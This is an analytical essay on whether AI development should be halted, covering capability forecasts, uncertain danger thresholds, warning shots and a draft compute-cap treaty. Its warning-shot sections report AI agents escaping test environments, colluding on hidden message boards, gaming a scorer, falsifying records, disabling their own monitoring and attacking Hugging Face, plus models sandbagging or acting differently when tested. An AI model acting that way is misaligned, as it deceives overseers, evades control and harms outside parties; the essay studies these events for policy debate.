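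In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then the best score has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year, up from the 6 points a year that non-reasoning models had been gaining. Epoch AI calculated this trend from models released up to June 2026 and extended it to the end of the year.

Scores over the next few months strayed from the trend line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of about 162 on June 9, and no newer model had beaten it by the start of September. Someone watching only the index could have thought progress was slowing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and on November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2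 was at the top of the expected range and about five months ahead of the line. Between June and November the record rose about twice as fast as the trend. These differences are approximate because Epoch recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

Christiano's side can point out that a straight line through two years of data came close to predicting the score of the world's best model five months later, but MIRI's side can reply that the line is only two years old. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend for non-reasoning models in September 2024 would have predicted a score of about 146 for November 2026, some 28 points too low. The trend changed because of a new way of training and using models, and nothing in the earlier scores showed that this was coming.

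Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines this change by fitting eight curves, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures of progress. Three of the measures had sped up, and two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted those best overall. Several accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. These three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to write a working program without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

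Capability has improved smoothly enough to forecast for a few months at a time, with an error of several months either way. Such forecasts are useful for predicting scores, but they would locate the danger only if someone knew which score was dangerous.

### Why a smooth score does not show where danger begins

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release widely and instead gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well an AI can exploit software flaws it already knows about. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

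Seven months is a small distance on a chart, but it made a large difference to what the model could do. Anthropic found that earlier models could rarely exploit a flaw to run any code they liked on someone else's machine, and that Mythos Preview often could. In one simulated network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, where every other model had failed all ten. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

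In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Mythos did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that AI had crossed a threshold at which its hacking abilities became frightening. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* also called it a dangerous threshold effect. On this reading, fairly smooth progress had sudden consequences, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect thresholds to work.

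The case also counts against MIRI to some extent, because Anthropic did find this threshold. It tested the model, saw what it could do and restricted it before the public had access. But Anthropic found the threshold only after training a model past it. There was still time to respond to a model that could hack, whereas if developers discovered MIRI's dangerous threshold in the same way, it would be too late to stop the AI.

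Even afterwards, outsiders could not agree on how large the jump had been. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder tests. The improvement in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, is still uncertain. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. In the code library curl, which people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

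High scores can also overstate what a model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. These models still lack something that the index doesn't measure. It might be essential to taking over the world or irrelevant to it, and developers might need ten years to supply it or only one more training run.

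Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes test results harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Help Net Security reported in November that, according to Anthropic, this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

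A model that suspects it is being tested is not necessarily deceiving anyone, and it may behave the same way regardless. But if it behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result on an alignment test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. If it holds back on a test of ability, its score is only a minimum estimate of what it can do. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, but they have to keep improving them as models get better at recognising tests.

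The dangerous level also depends on how secure other computers are and how the AI is used. An AI that could break into most computers in 2026 might break into far fewer after their owners had fixed the flaws. The same AI becomes more dangerous if a company runs a million copies of it or lets it control other machines. Even a perfect test of the model would therefore not find the threshold, because the threshold can change while the model stays the same.

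### What experts think about setting thresholds

AI companies and governments already use thresholds, though usually to decide when a model needs more safeguards, not to predict a takeover. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 how such thresholds should work. The researchers came from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

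They mostly agreed that the limits of existing tests make it hard to set capability thresholds and to tell when a model has exceeded one (an average of 1.21). They also agreed that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13), and that thresholds are harder to set without agreed accounts of how AI might cause harm (1.06). People in the private sector were less worried about the tests, averaging 0.67 against 1.46 for everyone else. They may know the tests better, or they may have a commercial interest in trusting them.

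Participants were much less sure about using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development. Support averaged 0.50, and only one of the 98 statements divided them more. Support was higher, at 0.83, for pausing when a model has exceeded a threshold and the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place, and higher still, at 1.27, for pausing when a model has crossed a "red line", which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. So most of these experts supported pausing at a red line, but they doubted that current tests could show where that line was.

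This gives some support to MIRI's claim that nobody can locate the threshold, but not to its case for a halt. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents whether the difficulty of setting thresholds was a reason to stop all work toward superintelligence. They also did not ask directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool at all, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds look more desirable. The answers are also two years old, and both the models and the tests have changed a great deal since.

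### From an unknown threshold to a yearly risk

A person who has no idea where the threshold lies still needs to say how far away it might be. Suppose it lies somewhere in the next R points of the Epoch index, with every point equally likely, and that the best model gains v points a year. The chance of crossing it within t years is

P(t) = v × t / R

until this reaches 1. At 14 points a year, a threshold somewhere in the next 100 points gives a 14% chance of crossing it in the first year. If it could be anywhere in the next 300 points, the chance is about 5%. Both ranges are invented, and nobody has evidence that the threshold lies within either of them.

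| Progress, in points a year | First-year chance if R = 100 | Years until the chance is 50% | First-year chance if R = 300 | Years until the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (non-reasoning models) | 6% | 8.3 | 2% | 25 |
| 14 (trend since September 2024) | 14% | 3.6 | 4.7% | 10.7 |
| 28 (twice that trend) | 28% | 1.8 | 9.3% | 5.4 |

Each row gives a timeline, even though the calculation assumes no knowledge of where in the range the threshold lies. Doubling the speed of progress doubles the first-year risk without any new information about the threshold. The choice of range matters just as much. With R = 1,000, the first-year chance at the present pace is only 1.4%, so someone who finds that range believable has little reason to expect the next model to cross the threshold.

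The example assumes that the threshold is equally likely to lie at any point in the range. If there is a 30% chance that it lies beyond the range or does not exist, the first-year risk falls from 14% to about 10%. If the nearest points are likelier than the distant ones, perhaps because AI already does much of the work of AI research, the risk is higher than the table shows. If a year passes and people can somehow tell that they have not crossed the threshold, only 86 of the original 100 points remain, so the chance of crossing it in the second year rises to 14/86, or about 16%.

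The arrival date still matters, even though MIRI is right that nobody can say which model will be the first dangerous one. Anyone who wants to halt AI now because the next model might be dangerous is assuming that the range of capability in which the dangerous level could lie is short, that progress is fast, or that even a risk of one or two percent a year is too high.

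## Whether to wait for a clear warning

If no test can show where the danger begins, governments could wait for something to go visibly wrong. Many people who reject a halt today would support one after a bad enough incident. They favour a conditional pause, a commitment to stop only if a specified danger sign or capability appears. MIRI advises against waiting for such a sign and gives its reasons on two pages of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *Will there be warning shots?* and *The Lemoine Effect*. It wrote the first in August 2025, a year before the behaviour of AI agents at OpenAI seriously tested the argument.

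### Why MIRI doubts that a warning would help

MIRI concludes that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a system much weaker than one able to defeat humanity, because an AI that capable would not give itself away with a clumsy attempt. MIRI also doesn't expect harm to grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, so people may get no clear warning while AIs are still weak enough to be safe.

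This assumes an AI that is patient and judges its own strength well. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an early 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions both assumptions. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a model with its own goals might expect to lose them and risk an early attempt. Models are far better at some tasks than at others, so one that could plan an escape might still overlook an obstacle. The post concedes that a model could hold back if it expected to pass its goals on to its successors.

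People may also explain away the warnings they get. MIRI calls this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and everyone else correctly dismisses it. When the technology improves enough to justify the alarm, it is hard to raise again because people have learned to ignore it. MIRI thinks some early signs were dismissed this way. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic lied to the researchers testing them, and a system built by Sakana AI tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. Around 2010, some people expected the whole world to take notice if an AI was caught lying to its creators.

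The Lemoine effect describes a real difficulty, but it is hard to test because MIRI can count every dismissed alarm as an example, even those that never prove justified. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, quoted the writer Gwern Branwen's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug.

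Even a real disaster might prompt the wrong response. MIRI imagines a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, after which AI companies argue that they must hurry to build AI for pandemic defence. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025, after it found that hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a cyberattack. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post that sides with MIRI, quotes Anthropic as writing that the abilities that made Claude useful in the attack "also make it crucial for cyber defense". Defenders do need good tools, but following Anthropic's argument would lead to more capable AI after every attack.

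MIRI cites research that makes viruses more dangerous as an example of society failing to learn from a shock. Experts had worried for years that such a virus might escape from a laboratory. Then COVID killed millions of people, and nobody could rule out a laboratory accident as the cause. The research had little benefit and few people did it, so MIRI thinks a ban would have required little sacrifice. Yet in August 2025 the work continued largely unhindered around the world, although MIRI notes that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

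Many people never believed that a laboratory was responsible for COVID, which weakens the comparison with AI. An AI company can keep records of what its agents did, which leaves less doubt about the cause of a disaster. MIRI's own example of air travel shows that people can learn from disasters. American investigators study every crash in depth, and fatal accidents now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. MIRI would reply that aviation already had an institution whose job was to learn from crashes. It wants governments to prepare a response to AI in advance for the same reason, and points out that the officials who used the September 11 attacks to justify overthrowing Iraq's government had wanted to do so before the attacks.

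MIRI also contrasts AI developers with the engineers of the Apollo programme. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, and they traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe. They also worked out why it spread so fast in the cabin's pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers cannot trace the behaviour to a specific fault in this way, so they retrain the model until it misbehaves less often. MIRI compares them to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is poisoning them.

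This is a good reason to doubt that accidents will teach developers how to build a safe superintelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt that accidents could trigger a pause, because governments can stop something before they understand it. In March 2019, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, long before investigators had finished their reports. Not knowing an accident's cause matters more when deciding whether AI development can safely resume.

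### The case for a conditional pause

A conditional pause would be easier to agree on than a halt. Most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI, even if they disagree about whether today's models come close. Companies would not have to stop anything they already do, and if the danger turned out to be remote or easy to manage, the world would have avoided a needless halt. Safety researchers could also study more powerful models before the pause began. By then governments would have stronger evidence, and might maintain the pause for longer than they would today.

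A specified trigger also answers Branwen's objection, because it settles in advance what the evidence would mean. Governments might agree, for example, to stop when a model can complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers, with 80% reliability. If a model passed that test, a company could not easily dismiss the result as a bug. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, on LessWrong, suggests another candidate, which is a model caught subverting security measures in a way that only an attempt to escape would explain. That would demonstrate both ability and misalignment, though it might happen too late.

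*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty of this kind. Any developer using more than a set amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) would have to accept audits of its models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. These risks include loss of control, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also said that much more significant regulatory action may well become justified, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" (quoted in *Preparing for a warning shot*).

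MIRI accepts conditional pauses as an extra safeguard but objects to relying on them while companies go on building more capable models. Under Article IV of its draft treaty, an international agency could pause even a permitted training run if monitoring showed worrying abilities or behaviour. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI acknowledged that policymakers mostly work by compromise, but held that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent extinction. If that is right, wider support for a weaker policy is worth little. MIRI thinks governments already have enough evidence to act, and that most of the remaining hope will be gone if they wait for evidence that nobody can dispute.

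### How much time a warning must leave

The dispute depends heavily on two lengths of time. Let L be the time between a sign that people recognise and the moment when AI crosses the dangerous threshold, and let D be the time governments need to agree on a stop and enforce it. Waiting succeeds only if a sign appears, governments decide to act on it, and L is longer than D:

P(waiting succeeds) = P(sign) × P(decision | sign) × P(L > D | decision)

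Suppose the chance of a recognisable sign is 80%, and the other two conditions each have a 50% chance of being met. Waiting then succeeds only 20% of the time, even though a warning is likely. With chances of 95%, 90% and 90%, it succeeds 77% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how MIRI can argue against waiting by showing that one of the three conditions is unlikely, or that all of them are somewhat doubtful, without proving that no warning will come.

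Supporters of a conditional pause must assume that L will be longer than D, probably by a good margin. Arms-control negotiations often take years. A pause by one company would be quicker, but Anthropic thinks it would accomplish much less because competitors would overtake that company, according to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report. Anthropic therefore wants companies in several countries to stop together and verify that the others have stopped, which takes longer to arrange. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that the world still has the political capacity to stop at all. This objection also applies to MIRI's halt.

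MIRI must assume that the time between a clear warning and superintelligence could easily be shorter than the time governments would need to halt development, or that governments would not recognise the warning. Either could be true whatever the arrival date. By itself this doesn't justify a halt today, because governments could also reduce the time they need. If they built MIRI's off switch now, they might be able to halt development within weeks of a warning.

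They could also lengthen L by choosing an earlier trigger. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, takes as its model the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A similar agreement would keep AI a set time short of a dangerous capability. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so governments that wanted a large margin might have to choose a trigger that present models have already met, and a conditional pause would then begin immediately.

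### The incidents of summer 2026

According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI's agents began breaking out of their test environments in May 2026 and soon reached the internet, with larger waves of activity in June. In July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. OpenAI gave a first, partial account only at the end of July, at least two months after the first breakouts, though it may not have noticed the breakouts for part of that time.

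The fuller account came from two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had set up a message board to help each other cheat on a test of hacking ability, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of those were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

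Although OpenAI was itself under investigation, it decided what the investigators could examine and limited them to one week in July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and OpenAI's own systems remained compromised after that week, but both matters were outside the agreed scope. So were OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the break-in. METR took no payment, and Greenblatt praised OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions.

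One of the three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast Yudkowsky had criticized for placing AI's arrival too late. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last clear one. She expected that within about six months agents would be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, from which they might eventually take over the company. Later agents could hide their tracks better, and companies could play down what they found. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* that he had become much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines.

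Public alarm followed in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety. Other researchers had left AI companies for similar reasons but attracted little attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought the attack and recent AI breakthroughs had already made the public more willing to listen, and that talk of mass extinction then spread further than even seasoned observers would have predicted. Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. TIME published Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), a long report on the alarm inside the industry.

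Others were unmoved. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that commentators had uncritically accepted the industry's account of how powerful the agents were. Poor restrictions help explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them cooperated in an attack. Researchers also told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). In November, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) described how the audience at a technology critic's book talk laughed when Wennerberg asked why people worried about extinction and people protesting against data centres had so little to do with each other.

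### What governments and companies did by December

The companies mostly responded with more disclosure and outside scrutiny. By mid-October, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Company leaders also proposed ways to pace development, but both companies released more capable models in November.

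Governments did several things, none of which stopped the work:

- In August, members of Congress demanded urgent action. The White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not release it to the public, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*.
- In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).
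- In October, President Trump created an AI task force, which the Washington Examiner covered in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).
- On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026).
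- On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026).
- In early December, Reuters (December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How MIRI's argument fared

MIRI's supplement left open whether there would be warning shots, so the events of 2026 can support or weaken its argument but not settle it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions that an incident must meet to lead to effective action. The post applies them to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and leaves rogue AI systems for later work. The conditions give a mixed result when applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

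| Condition | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Early enough to act on | Unknown, because nobody knows where the threshold is |
| Makes a strong impression | Weak at first, with no known injuries or lasting damage |
| Sudden | Partly, since the details emerged over several weeks |
| Unexpected | Yes, even to one of the investigators |
| People blame AI | Mostly, though some blamed poor security |
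| Hostility to further AI development | Yes, but companies kept releasing stronger models |
| A policy is ready | Draft treaties existed, but no government had adopted one |

The delay in disclosure fits MIRI's view well. The public learned of the breakouts months late and in pieces, and knew the scale of the July attack only because OpenAI gave outsiders access. No government ordered a halt, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost nobody expected a worldwide halt within a few months and a slow response can still end in strong action. Some people tried to explain the attack away, as we would expect from the Lemoine effect, although some people would be sceptical of any alarming event.

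The summer gave stronger evidence against MIRI's suggestion that people might never see anything unambiguously alarming while AIs were still weak enough to stop. The agents' misbehaviour was blatant, it happened outside a contrived experiment, and humanity survived it. People also took it seriously. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation in the United States had become much more likely after the midterm elections, though it would still need Trump's signature. Some experts changed their minds too. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had long argued that AI would progress smoothly, now thinks AIs might take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

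The contrast with Apollo 1 has been only partly tested. METR wants independent investigators to test whether they can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs, and whether a developer's remedy would address the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If investigators succeed, developers will be closer to NASA's position than MIRI believes. However, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

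One of the three chances in the formula therefore looks better, because a recognisable sign did appear over the summer. It is still unclear whether governments will decide to stop, and nobody can yet measure how much time the sign left them. Cotra estimates that agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. More than half of the time until then had passed by early December, and governments were still drafting bills and preparing investigations.

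## Whether a halt becomes harder to enforce with delay

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips, and the data centres that house them are large enough for satellites to find. Governments could therefore locate and inspect nearly every project capable of advancing toward superintelligence. MIRI doubts that they will always be able to do so. If dangerous AI can one day be built on a few ordinary computers, governments that wait until then to impose a halt may be unable to enforce it. Even someone who expects superintelligence in 2070 could therefore have a reason to act now, because governments might lose the means of enforcement long before that date.

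In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that stopping "gets harder every month" (*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*). *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI's governance team, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

### The draft agreement

MIRI's most detailed plan is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and be the first two members of its Executive Council. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections and updates the rules. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other states, using sanctions if necessary.

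The central rules cap training compute, counted in arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

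Many models already exceed the upper cap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty notes that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using these models but could not train larger ones. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to cap ability rather than compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap low partly to leave room for improvements in training methods.

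To make the caps enforceable, countries would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, and to bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing AIs. Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check that nobody was training a prohibited model, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

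Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is practical because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes. The provision for surprise inspections looks weak because each one needs the consent of the whole council. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence services.

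Over a year ago, Scher and colleagues wrote that their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, though they accepted that the political will was missing. They added that advances in AI abilities or training methods could make it less effective. Their treaty lets existing AIs keep running because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research. That assumption already looks doubtful, since the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up suggests that newer models can do a good deal. If so, a treaty signed now might also have to control what existing AIs work on, which is much harder to verify than whether somebody is training a new one.

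### How better methods wear away a compute cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose that better methods triple what a given amount of compute achieves each year. After t years, a cap of C operations permits what would take

C × 3ᵗ

operations today. Since 3⁵ = 243, the cap of 10²⁴ would after five years permit a model that would now take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 24 times the level that GPT-4 was the first to pass.

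The treaty's technical body could lower the cap as methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, then after five years it would have to divide the cap by 243, to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, to keep excluding the same models. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored, could do that much in three days. Inspectors would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy enough to find, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. At the same rate of improvement, a single H100 could do after two and a half years what sixteen can do now.

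### How fast methods are improving

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also citing a 2024 study, gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year.

More recent estimates are often higher, but very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averaged the data. It forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A LessWrong commenter thought the 60-fold estimate was too high.

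| Yearly improvement | What the 10²⁴ cap would permit after five years, in today's operations | Years until one H100 can do what sixteen do now |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10²⁹ | 1.2 |
| 20-fold (MIRI's one-year forecast) | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 0.9 |

The last two rows are hard to believe as five-year forecasts, because the fastest estimates rest on only a couple of years of data. MIRI's post also measures catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can match an ability that some model already has. They can do this partly by training a small model on the output of a larger one. This method would help someone copy the best existing AI cheaply, but it would help much less with surpassing it.

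The price of having an AI do a task can also fall because chips become cheaper or sellers compete harder, but neither change lets a training run of a fixed size achieve more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues that tried to remove both effects from the price data and found a remaining improvement of about threefold a year.

It is also unclear how much small clusters would benefit from the improvement. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations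 and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

If most progress is like this, small hidden clusters will benefit less than the averages suggest, and a cap on compute would itself slow progress. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³. Epoch AI also points out that AI improved over the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale.

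### Why MIRI adds a research ban

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well, because better methods can make up for less compute. They worry about steady improvement, but also about single discoveries equal to years of it. The transformer, for example, cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold, or roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. Somebody might also find a very different approach that needs little compute, which would make the caps almost useless.

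Article VIII of the treaty covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways to train one model across many sites. Such training methods would let a violator combine clusters that are each too small to notice. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

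A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips. The treaty provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside some organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think that only some hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work, so governments could keep track of many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most scientists don't want to break the law. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach unnoticed. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would achieve far less once AI can do the research itself.

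Scher and colleagues are unhappy about restricting research, which they say is normally a bad idea. But they argue that if methods kept improving, home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. Governments would then have to monitor those too, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

### Whether the argument holds if superintelligence is far off

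If the research ban failed completely, a compute cap could still work for some time. Let R be the compute that dangerous AI would take with today's methods, C the most that a violator could use without anyone noticing, and g the yearly improvement in methods. The cap stops working after

log(R / C) / log(g) years.

If C is 10²⁴ operations (two years' work for sixteen H100s) and g is 3, the cap lasts about six years when R is 10²⁷ and about nineteen when R is 10³³. Both values of R are invented, because nobody knows the real one. But someone who thinks superintelligence is far away because it needs vastly more compute must think R is very large, and should expect a cap to stay enforceable for a long time. The biggest companies will also have enough compute to train dangerous AI well before anyone can do it secretly on a small cluster.

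The argument from steady improvement in methods therefore depends on timing, because it makes a halt urgent only if the danger is fairly close. Someone who expects a long wait because researchers are missing some essential idea has a different concern. When that idea comes, it might need so little compute that the cap would fail without warning.

The spread of hardware depends less on when superintelligence will arrive. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Smuggling is also a problem, and he cites a March 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Governments might also hide data centres from one another once they see AI as a military asset. All this could happen by 2035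 even if superintelligence were not possible until 2070.

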